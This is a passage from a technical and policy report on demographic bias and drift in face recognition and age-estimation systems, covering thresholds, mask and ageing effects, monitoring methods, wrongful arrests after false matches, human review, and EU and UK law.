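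These factors are uncertain because the image generator made some groups' faces too similar to each other. A second generator halved the effect. Geradts also tested six systems on two collections of real celebrity photos. A single calibration overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for white faces in both collections, but the effect was much smaller in the collection with better images. The results for Black faces are less clear, because the paper describes their ratios as too high in both collections, but its table shows no shift in one and a factor of about 1.3 in the other.

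Calibrating separately for each group requires the same group labels as setting separate thresholds. Geradts considers this impractical because someone would have to establish the suspect's group and include it in the calculation of the evidence. Separate calibration also didn't improve the overall quality of the ratios.

An alternative works without labels. The system compares the search picture with several hundred other faces of mixed origin, takes the 100 highest scores, and calculates:

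normalised score = (score − mean of those 100 scores) ÷ their standard deviation

A face that resembles many strangers gets a high mean, which lowers its normalised scores. On synthetic video, normalisation reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12. On real faces at security-camera quality, that ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. But on real surveillance images of 130 people, most of them Croatian, normalisation gave 4 to 7% of pairs of different people a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly counts as evidence that they are the same person. A version that used all the comparison faces, not just the 100 most similar, kept such errors to 0.5% on the same images, although it usually did less to narrow the gaps between groups. A laboratory would have to test either version on its own kind of images before using it in court.

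### Leaving some cases undecided

A deployer can also set two thresholds and give no automatic answer to people whose scores fall between them. Suppose the age check passes people with an estimate of 25 or more, refuses those below 15, and requires a document from everyone else. Among 26-year-olds whose ages it underestimates by three years on average, it would pass 31%, require a document from 67% and refuse 2%. A single threshold of 25, with no option to show a document, would refuse 69% of them.

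This makes the mistakes on adults easier to correct, but it doesn't help with the 10.6% of 17-year-olds who pass because the system overestimates their age. Only a higher upper threshold can reduce that number. The extra checks also fall unequally, since only 40% of the 26-year-olds whose age the system estimates correctly would face them. An adult without documents may be no better off than if the system had refused them outright.

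Testers should count the unanswered cases for each group, along with the faces that an algorithm fails to process. The commercial system in Geradts's study failed to process 22% of the images at its default minimum face size. These were mostly small faces from security cameras and video, the kind of images on which the groups differed most. A less strict setting cut the failures to 3.3%.

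## Watching for drift after deployment

A classifier can become less accurate after release even if nobody alters it, because the people it classifies and the cameras that photograph them keep changing. The deployer needs to find out what has changed before trying to fix the problem, since new training photos help with only some changes.

### What can change

The mix of users can change. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1% for group A and 8% for group B.

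If B makes up 5% of users: (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 8%) = 1.35%

If B makes up 30% of users: (0.70 × 1%) + (0.30 × 8%) = 3.1%

The overall error rate has more than doubled, but the model is the same and no individual is more likely to get a wrong answer. The model worked badly for group B from the start. The overall rate can also fall without the model improving. If members of B get tired of being rejected and stop using the system, so that they fall to 2% of users, the overall rate drops to 1.14%.

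The proportion of people in each category can also change, which *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls label shift. If children become a larger share of a site's visitors, they will also make up a larger share of the people who pass its age check, even if the false positive rate stays the same.

The same people can also start to look different to the camera, for example if they change their hair, wear masks, or buy phones that smooth their skin in every selfie. This is called covariate shift, meaning that the images change while the right category for any given image stays the same. Adding training photos that show the new look should help.

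In concept drift, the link between appearance and category changes, so the correct label for the same image changes too. Short hair may be good evidence that a student is male in one decade and poor evidence in another. In a liveness check, natural skin texture stops being a sign of a live person once forgers learn to imitate it. Adding more old photos to the training data doesn't help, because they reflect the old link.

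Face recognition has a further problem, which is that the stored photo gets older. An ordinary classifier doesn't use one.

### Sex classifiers on a century of school portraits

Holzinger and Colletti measured drift with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. They trained sex classifiers on all the photos up to a certain period, then tested them on later ones. A mid-sized network of a common type was right for 92.8% of new photos from the last period it had trained on, but only about 79% of photos from later periods. A much simpler network lost the least accuracy, 7.1 points, but it started at only 69.3%. Networks that had already learned from other images, and needed only a new final layer, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

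These averages cover gaps of many decades, and the researchers shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a commercial classifier loses in a year or two. They also don't separate the effects of hair, clothing and cameras.

A developer with dated photos can run a similar test over a shorter period, for example by training on photos up to 2022 and testing on photos from each later year. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes ways to express such results in years. On satellite images, one model stayed acceptable for about five years on average. That number depends on what counts as acceptable, and faces may change faster or slower than land.

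### Face masks in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic quickly changed the images that cameras captured, within weeks, and NIST could compare algorithms from before and after it began. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 face recognition algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020. Each algorithm compared webcam photos from US border crossings with photos from immigration applications. NIST used software to add masks to the webcam photos only. The test used 6.2 million photos of a million people, with thresholds that allowed one false match in 100,000.

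The best algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% of those whose masks hid about 70% of the face. Other algorithms that had failed for fewer than 1% of bare faces failed for 20% to 50% of masked ones. A second attempt often helps a traveller who looked away the first time, but it may not help if the algorithm often fails on masked faces.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) repeated the test with 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. The table compares the two generations.

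| | Before mid-March 2020 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median algorithm's false non-match rate, mask below the nose | about 10 times the rate for bare faces | about 6 times |
| The same, mask over the nose | about 25 times | about 20 times |
| The same, mask up to near the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |
| Failures among algorithms that did well on bare faces but poorly on masks | 20–50% | 10–40% |

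Accuracy on masked faces partly recovered, with the median error rate falling by about a quarter. Some developers cut their error rates by as much as a factor of ten, and the best algorithms reached 2.4% to 5%, roughly the technology's error rate on unmasked faces in mid-2017. Retraining on masked faces probably explains the improvement, but NIST didn't know which algorithms developers had adapted for masks, or how.

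The second test also found a rise in false matches, which a count of rejections would have missed. When the stored photo showed a mask too, many algorithms rejected fewer genuine users than when only the new photo did. But at the same threshold, most of them wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a stranger would find it far easier to unlock a phone whose owner had enrolled while wearing a mask. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates about constant.

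Real masks fit less neatly than drawn ones and can affect a camera's exposure. NIST also postponed reporting results by demographic group, so neither test shows whether masks widened the gaps between groups. Both tests covered only one-to-one recognition. A mask also hides the mouth and chin from an age or emotion classifier, but the classifier could fail differently, by giving a wrong answer instead of no match.

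### How quickly people outgrow a stored photo

Most of the worry about ageing concerns children. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) used photos of 919 children aged 2 to 18. At a false match rate of 0.1%, its combination of two algorithms accepted 90.2% of same-child pairs taken a year apart and 73.3% of pairs taken three years apart. *Face Recognition In Children* (Bahmani and Schuckers, 2022) reported higher acceptance rates using good photos and a newer network, MagFace, with 98.3% after six months and 94.9% after three years. Similarity scores still fell measurably within six months, but much of the earlier study's error evidently came from its weaker system.

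*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) extended the same collection to eight years and 330 children, again using MagFace. The study kept one threshold for all ages. The table shows the share of same-child pairs accepted.

| Age at first photo | 0.5–2 years later | 2.5–4 years | 4.5–6 years | 6.5–8 years | Children in the last group |
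|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 86.7% | 63.1% | 20 |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% | 95.2% | 85.9% | 80.2% | 43 |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 85.7% | 65.6% | 51 |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 39 |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 4 |

In the first six years after the stored photo is taken, the time elapsed matters far more than the child's age in the photo. After that, the results are erratic. The 72.2% figure is based on four children, yet its published margin of error is only about three percentage points either way, which suggests the calculation treated repeated photos of the same child as separate evidence.

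For infants, though, a more recent photo would not make such a system usable. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), the same network accepted only 47.6% of same-child pairs from the first two sessions of a two-year study.

Adults' faces change more slowly than children's. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) compressed each face into a template of 64 or 128 bits and counted how many bits differed as people aged. The median drift per decade was 1.36 bits for the short template and 2.57 for the long one, or about 2% of each template. Accuracy was slightly worse for older people. On this evidence, an organisation that stores children's photos should replace them every three or four years, but can keep adults' photos much longer.

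Some experimental age estimators use a stored photo. *Few-Shot Personalized Age Estimation* (2026) gave the model an earlier picture of the same person at a known age. A picture from around the same age improved the estimate by up to three years, but one from more than ten years away made the estimate worse than using no picture. In almost all the training pairs, the two pictures were taken within ten years of each other, so the model had not learned to handle larger gaps.

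### Keeping an old version

A deployer can also fall behind by keeping old software after better versions come out. Even if the old version's error rates don't change, people still suffer errors that an update could have prevented.

The UK's Police National Database, whose unequal error rates the previous section described, gained face searches in 2013, and its software was upgraded in 2021, according to the Home Office. Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, as Wilding and Boffey report, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The database was still using the 2021 upgrade, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, when the National Physical Laboratory tested it. When the results were published in December 2025, Cognitec was selling version 5.9.

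Elke Oberg, Cognitec's marketing manager, told Biometric Update that the later releases were more accurate and had "significantly minimized bias". The company had also completely replaced the part that finds faces in a picture. NIST's figures give some independent support. For West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, Cognitec's false match rate fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one from 2024. But the police used neither version, and Oberg places the 2024 algorithm between those in releases 5.5 and 5.9. Only a test of 5.9 on the laboratory's photos could show how many false matches an update would have avoided.

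Police in New South Wales, Australia, kept a Cognitec algorithm from 2011 until 2025 without updating it. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators could insist on time limits in contracts. A limit would force a decision about whether to replace the software, but replacing it also has risks. A new version may score faces on a different scale, so that the old threshold lets through too many false matches. It can also be less accurate for one group even if it is more accurate on average. The deployer should test both versions on the same photos before switching.

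### What to log, and how to find the errors nobody reports

For each check, a deployer can log the date, software version, threshold, score, answer, device type, image quality and whether the software failed to process the image. It should also log any later correction, such as a passport that showed the user's real age. None of this requires keeping the photo. Image quality matters because users may submit pictures the system wasn't designed to handle. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found police uploading blurred images and images with several faces to the UK system.

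Logs of this kind can show that something has changed, but not whether the answers are wrong. If the average estimated age falls by two years, the users may be younger or the estimates may be too low. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes mathematical limits on how much anyone can learn about accuracy and fairness without true labels.

A model's confidence isn't a reliable way to detect drift. *Faces or Models?* (2026) tested five facial expression classifiers and found all of them less accurate on older faces than on young ones, by 11.7 to 15.2 points. For three of the five, the average gap between confidence and accuracy also rose, from 0.10–0.20 on young faces to 0.18–0.33 on older ones. If such a classifier's users grew older, it would make more errors and its confidence would be less useful for detecting them.

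Complaints also give a biased sample of a classifier's errors. An adult whom an age check refuses may complain or show a document, but a child who passes has no reason to do either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the labelled cases are a biased selection, unless the tester can justify assumptions about how those cases were selected.

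The deployer can avoid this by choosing people at random for a document check, including people who passed. Because under-age users who pass are rare, it makes sense to check more of the people whose scores are close to the threshold and to weight the results:

estimated errors = sum, over the errors found, of 1 ÷ chance of being chosen

Suppose a site checks 20% of the users who pass narrowly and 1% of those who pass easily. Each child it finds among the narrow passes represents 5 children, and each one among the easy passes represents 100. If it finds 12 children in the first group and 1 in the second, it estimates that (12 × 5) + (1 × 100) = 160 children passed. More than half of that total comes from a single child, so the estimate is rough. It will also be too low if under-age users leave when the site asks for a document. For a second source of data, the deployer can pay volunteers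 of known age from each demographic group to go through a copy of the check every month.

### Alarms for each group

Fairness can get worse while overall performance looks stable, as *KAISEN* (2026), on models that predict medical risk, points out. It applies a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to each group's results. This method adds up small excesses until they are too large to be luck:

new total = previous total + (error rate in this batch − expected rate − allowance), or 0 if that is negative

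Suppose a group has an expected error rate of 5%, with an allowance of 1 percentage point and an alarm at 6 points. If the group's error rate rises to 8%, each batch adds 2 points to the running total, and the alarm goes off at the third batch. If the group makes up 5% of users, the overall error rate rises by only 0.15 points. That is less than the allowance, so an alarm on the overall rate would probably never go off.

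Each batch must include enough people from each group. If a group has only 20 people in a batch, one extra error raises its error rate by 5 percentage points, so false alarms will be common. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift.

Tests of the method outside biometrics give mixed results. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that it quickly caught a sharp, lasting fall in the share of cancers detected, in simulated batches of 1,000 images. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied the method to 21 combinations of model and dataset, from areas such as lending and law school. It raised an alarm within two steps for nine of them, because they had exceeded the fairness limit from the start. For five more, it raised an alarm seven or eight steps into a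 simulated shift, and for the other seven it never did. In one of those seven, unfairness briefly passed the limit but didn't add up to enough to trigger an alarm, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove to a deployer that nothing has changed.

Even without an alarm, deployers should fully retest the system for each group after a new camera, app or software version, a launch in another country, a rise in unprocessed images, or an outside test that finds a fault. Regularly scheduled retests catch slow changes, and some deployers are legally required to monitor anyway. Ngan and colleagues advise system owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images, because algorithms differ so much.

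To find the cause of an alarm, the deployer can first run the current software on the sealed test photos from before launch. If the results differ from the original ones, somebody has changed the software or its settings. Otherwise, the change is in the users or their images. If error rates within each group are stable, the mix of people has probably changed. If errors rise on one type of phone, the camera is the likely cause. If they rise across all devices and groups, the link between appearance and category may have changed, and the developer needs newly labelled examples.

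### Retraining on the system's own answers

The cheapest source of recent training data is a system's own past checks, with its answers used as the labels. Training on this data can't correct the system's mistakes, because the model learns them as correct answers. A test that uses the same labels won't reveal the mistakes either. The new version can be worse than the old one, as happened in one of Dong and colleagues' self-labelling experiments.

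Labels from documents can mislead too. Suppose a site asks for a document only when the estimated age is under 25. Adults show one and most children leave, so the new training set has many young-looking adults and almost no children. A model trained on it learns that young-looking faces usually belong to adults. It gives 17-year-olds higher age estimates, so more of them pass.

In face recognition, an officer who wrongly confirms a match creates a training pair that labels photos of two people as the same person. Such pairs will come most often from the groups whose members the software already confuses with each other most, so training on them could make these errors even more common in those groups.

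Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the original verified photos in the training set and adding photos of people from the random document checks, with their consent and regardless of the answer the system gave. They also need to compare the retrained model with the old one for each group, using test photos that neither model labeled. If the new model is worse for any group, the deployer can keep using the old one while the developer looks for better data.

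## How classification errors become unequal treatment

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the deployer does next. A website may turn away an adult, an immigration official may disbelieve a child, and the police may suspect an innocent person. The same gap in error rates between two groups can therefore cause annoyance in one use and months in jail in another. People's decisions before and after the software runs can also widen the gap.

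### Adults whom an age check refuses

An online age check usually shuts an adult out only after two failures. The classifier stops the adult, who then has no other way to prove their age:

share of adults refused = share stopped by the classifier × share of those with no other proof

Suppose a check stops 20% of the adults in group A and 40% of those in group B. Of the adults it stops, 5% in A and 15% in B have no passport, driving licence or other accepted proof. The site then refuses 1% of A's adults and 6% of B's. The classifier's error rate is only twice as high for B, but B's refusal rate is six times as high.

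Adults who do have documents also lose anonymity when they have to show them, because a passport reveals their name and a face estimate does not. If the software underestimates the ages of one group, its members have to identify themselves more often than other adults to see the same page.

The legal age limit affects who is wrongly stopped. UK sites that must confirm a visitor is over 18 often set the threshold at 25, so they stop many people in their twenties. Since December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. If a platform there set its threshold at 16 and used the estimator from the section on thresholds, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 4 years, it would stop 16% of 20-year-olds and 0.6% of 26-year-olds. In a group whose ages the estimator underestimates by three years on average, those figures would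 rise to 40% and 4%. This check would stop far fewer adults than one with the UK threshold, but those it stopped could lose an account, along with its contacts and photos.

In NIST's test, one of the algorithms that wrongly stopped the fewest adults still stopped men about twice as often as women. The test uses official photos, so live websites may get different results. A site can't count its wrongful refusals from its ordinary logs, because an adult who gives up leaves the same record as a child who gives up.

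### Asylum seekers who say they are children

An age estimate may carry much more weight when an asylum seeker has no documents to prove their age. Errors in either direction can also cause serious harm, because officials may house a child with adult strangers or place an adult among children.

The next table applies the same hypothetical estimator to this problem.

| Threshold for treating someone as an adult | 17-year-olds above it | 17-year-olds above it, if estimates are three years too high | 22-year-olds below it |
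|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 69% | 16% |
| 25 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 77% |

With a threshold of 18, the software would classify two in five 17-year-olds as adults. A threshold of 25 would protect most of them from this error but leave officials without an answer for most 22-year-olds. The software would then mainly settle the cases of people who look well over 25, which officials already find easiest.

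The estimates may also be less accurate for asylum seekers than for the people in published tests. One of the most accurate algorithms in NIST's test was far more likely to misclassify a 17-year-old girl as an adult if she was born in East Africa than if she was born in Eastern Europe. NIST's six regions of birth leave out the Middle East, where many asylum seekers come from. A hard journey may make a teenager look older, and a training set of smartphone users at home probably contains few such faces.

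Defenders of the software can argue that because officials already judge age by appearance, the software should be compared with their guesses rather than with people's true ages. That is a good reason to test both on the same people, but it doesn't yet justify using the software, since Ganel and colleagues found that several human biases about age were stronger in AI estimators. According to POST, the Home Office planned its tests for 2026 and might use the estimates as advice from 2027. On that timetable, the harm to asylum seekers is still a risk. Whether treating the estimates as advice would protect a child depends on how willing officials are to disagree with them.

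### People who become suspects after a false match

Police forces and shops look for suspects with face recognition rather than classifiers, so the evidence on suspicion concerns recognition. Most of the documented cases are American, and even the American count is uncertain. Biometric Update knew of 10 false arrests in August 2025, nine of them of Black people. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), name 14 people, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) puts the number at 15 by June. Lawyers for one of the 15, Robert Dillon, said that month that there had been more than two dozen since 2019 (News4JAX, 2026). The ACLU is among those representing Dillon, so the larger number may rest on a looser definition.

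Cases can take years to come to light. None of the 14 arrests that Yu and Wessler list took place in 2026, and their latest addition is an arrest from June 2021. Their list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). All these counts are therefore minimums. Calculating a rate of wrongful arrest would also require knowing how many searches US police make.

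The case of Kimberlee Williams, the newest on the list, shows how a weak lead can turn into a warrant. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posed as bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A member ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. The identification sounded firmer each time, although the only new evidence was officers' own comparisons of the photos. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

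Police ignored similar warning signs in other cases. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked, Porcha Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Four of the 14 people, including Kimberlee Williams and Dillon, lived far from the crime, and police apparently never checked whether they could have been there.

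Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to tainted line-ups. A fair line-up protects an innocent suspect because a witness who is guessing is equally likely to pick any of the photos. But face recognition selects people who look like the offender, so a person it selects stands out among randomly chosen photos, and the witness's choice mostly repeats the software's match. Dillon's arrest followed this pattern. A sheriff's employee ran a face recognition search on grainy pictures of a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's, and a restaurant worker then picked Dillon's photo from a line-up. Another employee had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

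Police described the result in Dillon's case as a 93% match. That number measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same man. In a large enough database, several strangers may score as high. Action News Jax reports that Jalil Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail in Florida after an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications, although he had been in North Carolina at the time of the crime. Prosecutors considered this evidence enough for an arrest. If the witnesses chose from a line-up built around the match, their identifications were not independent of it.

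Suspicion can also start with a private business. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) describes how police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face. Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted customers over incorrect matches, expelled some and searched an 11-year-old girl. Flagged customers were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

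A wrongful arrest can lead to another. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how British police arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody. The police had his photo only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and they have now taken a second photo.

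### Ten wanted people in a crowd of 100,000

A low false alarm rate can still mean that many alerts are wrong, because almost everyone a camera scans is innocent. Suppose the police scan 100,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are wanted, and the system detects 9 of the 10. One group makes up 10% of the crowd and has a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The rate for everyone else is 0.005%. If wanted people are equally common in both groups, the results are:

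| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Wanted people detected | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 64% | 49% |

The group makes up a tenth of the crowd but accounts for more than half of the false alarms. An officer who has learned from experience that about half of all alerts are correct would trust alerts about the group far too much.

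The last row depends on how many of the 10 wanted people belong to the group. If 3 did, 35% of the group's alerts would be correct, but its innocent members would still face the same five false alarms. If each pass were independent, someone from the group who walked past the camera on 250 working days would have about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 1.2% for someone outside the group. In reality, a person who closely resembles somebody on the watchlist is likely to be stopped repeatedly, while most other people are likely never to be stopped.

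Actual results can be much better than this. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police in London had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that about three million faces were scanned. Per 100,000 faces, that is 0.3 false alarms instead of 9.5, and about 60 correct alerts instead of 9. The difference reflects both a lower error rate and a larger number of wanted people in the crowd. However, 10 errors are too few to compare error rates between groups reliably.

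Other police figures are similar but harder to check. The Met announced one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, but Statewatch notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and reported nine incorrect alerts. Bot Mutiny says a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

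### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Experiments give reasons to doubt how well people catch false matches, although police forces and governments usually answer concerns about these errors by pointing out that a person checks each match. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants decided whether any of the faces it proposed showed the applicant. They were wrong more than half the time for adults and more than 60% of the time for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

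A machine's answer can also sway the person who checks it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the volunteers believed a computer or a person had made the decision. They could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled as a match. The volunteers were not police officers and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in an investigation.

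Even careful reviewers find false matches hard to reject, because the software has already discarded the strangers who look nothing like the suspect. Suppose an officer would reject 95% of randomly chosen strangers but only 60% of close lookalikes. The officer would then accept 400 of 1,000 false matches who closely resemble the suspect, compared with 50 of 1,000 random strangers.

Review can reduce the number of errors without making them more equal. In the crowd example, if officers reject 90% of the false alarms in both groups, the first group still gets 53% of those that remain. If officers find that group's faces harder to compare and reject only 70% of its false alarms, while still rejecting 90% of the others, 1.5 false alarms remain for that group and 0.45 for everyone else. The first group's share then rises to 77%.

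In the UK, an operator and an investigator are supposed to check each possible match from a retrospective facial recognition (RFR) search of the Police National Database. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police in England and Wales, examined these searches of recorded images and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

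The inspectors' figures also show how much checking the searches require. Police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's blog post. About 216,000 searches therefore returned at least one face for someone to accept or reject. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland got 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. If correct matches were equally rare in England and Wales, officers would have to reject every face returned in about 36 of every 37 searches that produced a possible match. This is only a rough estimate because the forces may count matches differently.

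Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said that police remain committed to responsible use. The inspectors described the worst cases as few, and the inspection doesn't show that review usually fails. But forces don't always log their searches, so nobody can count those cases from the records. In August 2026, the data protection regulator's audits of five forces also found more problems with retrospective searches than with live cameras, and gaps in oversight and training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

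A similar dispute about fault arose in Florida. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system that produced the match with Dillon, blames "a people problem" and insists that its results are never "matches", Biometric Update reports. The office is right that a result is not a match, and most police policies already tell officers this. But Yu and Wessler's cases show that a written warning often isn't enough.

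### Causes other than the training data

A group can suffer more false suspicion for several reasons, and they multiply:

wrongful stops per person = scans per person × false matches per scan × share of false matches that officers act on

Biased training data mainly affects the second factor. The first can be just as unequal. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom South Wales Police officers selected for face checks, but about 7% of the population, according to figures that Bot Mutiny reports. Per head, officers checked them about 4.2 times as often as other people:

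(24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93) = 4.2

If error rates were equal, they would still have about 4.2 times as many false matches per person. If their error rate were also twice as high, the ratio would be about 8.4. Better training data could remove only that doubling.

The police also choose where to put the cameras. The Met first used live face recognition at Notting Hill Carnival, the biggest Afro-Caribbean cultural event in Europe, according to Computer Weekly. Police in Essex paused their live cameras after a study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Such a difference can arise without anyone being misidentified, if a system correctly recognises Black people on a watchlist more often than white people on it. A wanted white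 person then has a better chance of walking past undetected.

In a search of recorded images, the people at risk of a false match are those in the database. The UK's custody photos include many that the police should have deleted. Computer Weekly cites one official estimate of "hundreds of thousands" and another, by the former biometrics commissioner Fraser Sampson, of probably several million. Groups that the police arrest more often are overrepresented in these photos, and changing the recognition network would not remove anyone from the database.

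Image quality also matters. In 2017, the commissioner Paul Wiles warned that custody photos of uneven quality could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The complaint in Dillon's case describes the search pictures as phone photos of a computer screen showing security footage.

Researchers have seldom traced a particular person's harm to training data. Yu and Wessler cite studies of unequal false match rates, but they don't trace any of the 14 arrests to a network's training data. To do so, an investigator would need the version of the software that police used, the search image and the database as it was on the day of the search. The investigator would then need to retrain the network on a different mix of faces and see whether the false match disappeared. Vendors rarely share their training data,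 and some defendants don't learn that police used face recognition.

The evidence linking training data to wrongful arrests is therefore indirect. Experiments show that the training mix can change error rates, and tests of finished systems find large gaps between groups. It is reasonable to infer that training data contributed to some wrongful arrests. But Black people's large share of the known US cases could also reflect who is in mugshot databases, whom the police look for and how carefully officers check the results. Publicity also affects which cases are known. Several of the people in more recent cases are white.

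### The objection that fairer software leaves unjust uses in place

Valdivia, Corbera-Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz (2023) argue in *There is an elephant in the room* that research on fairness in biometrics is too narrow because it concentrates on differences in error rates and neglects how governments use the systems, for example to control borders and sort migrants. In their view, a fairness correction can't bring justice to an institution that is already broken or exists to discriminate.

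They also argue that biometric systems will always be biased, building on earlier proofs that different definitions of fairness conflict. The crowd example shows this conflict. Suppose engineers reduce the false alarm rate to 0.005% for everyone, the system detects 90% of wanted people in each group, and 3 of the 10 wanted people belong to the smaller group. An alert is then correct 84% of the time for that group and 58% of the time for everyone else, even though the error rates are equal. To make alerts equally reliable, the engineers would have to make the error rates unequal again.

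This mathematical argument weakens as errors become rare. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any group at some thresholds, so error rates did not differ between groups. The political argument doesn't depend on errors. A flawless system would still search photos that the police were supposed to delete, and South Wales officers could still check some groups far more often than others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly considers police face recognition too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

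Supporters of technical fixes can answer that people are already exposed to these systems. Fewer false matches would benefit Black women in the UK's police database now, whatever Parliament eventually decides about the searches. Gikay (2026), responding to a Home Office consultation, opposes bans for a different reason. He writes that face recognition has proved effective in catching suspects and people wanted by the courts, and that banning it prevents anyone from gathering the evidence needed to design safeguards against bias. His argument is more persuasive for a limited trial with published results than for routine use, which the UK police continued for years while the evidence of bias was not public.

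The two sides disagree less about online age checks, where almost everyone accepts that some sites should keep children out and a more accurate age estimate helps both children and adults. They disagree most when the person scanned has nothing to gain from being recognised. In those cases, a fairer algorithm may also make it easier for a government to justify wider use. If a police force halves its false alarm rate and then scans four times as many faces, it will wrongly flag twice as many people.

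## What the law requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act directly regulates the data on which developers train some biometric systems, but those rules do not apply until 2 December 2027. UK law requires public bodies to consider discrimination before and while they use a system, whoever built it. The United States has no general federal law on the subject, but state privacy laws and consumer protection law cover parts of it. None of these rules sets a maximum difference between groups' error rates.

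### Banned, high-risk or neither

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a facial image counts as biometric data only if the processing allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The European Commission points out in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that the AI Act drops this condition. A network that estimates age from a face therefore processes biometric data even if it can't identify the person. Software that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing also processes biometric data, but software that infers them from the words typed does not.

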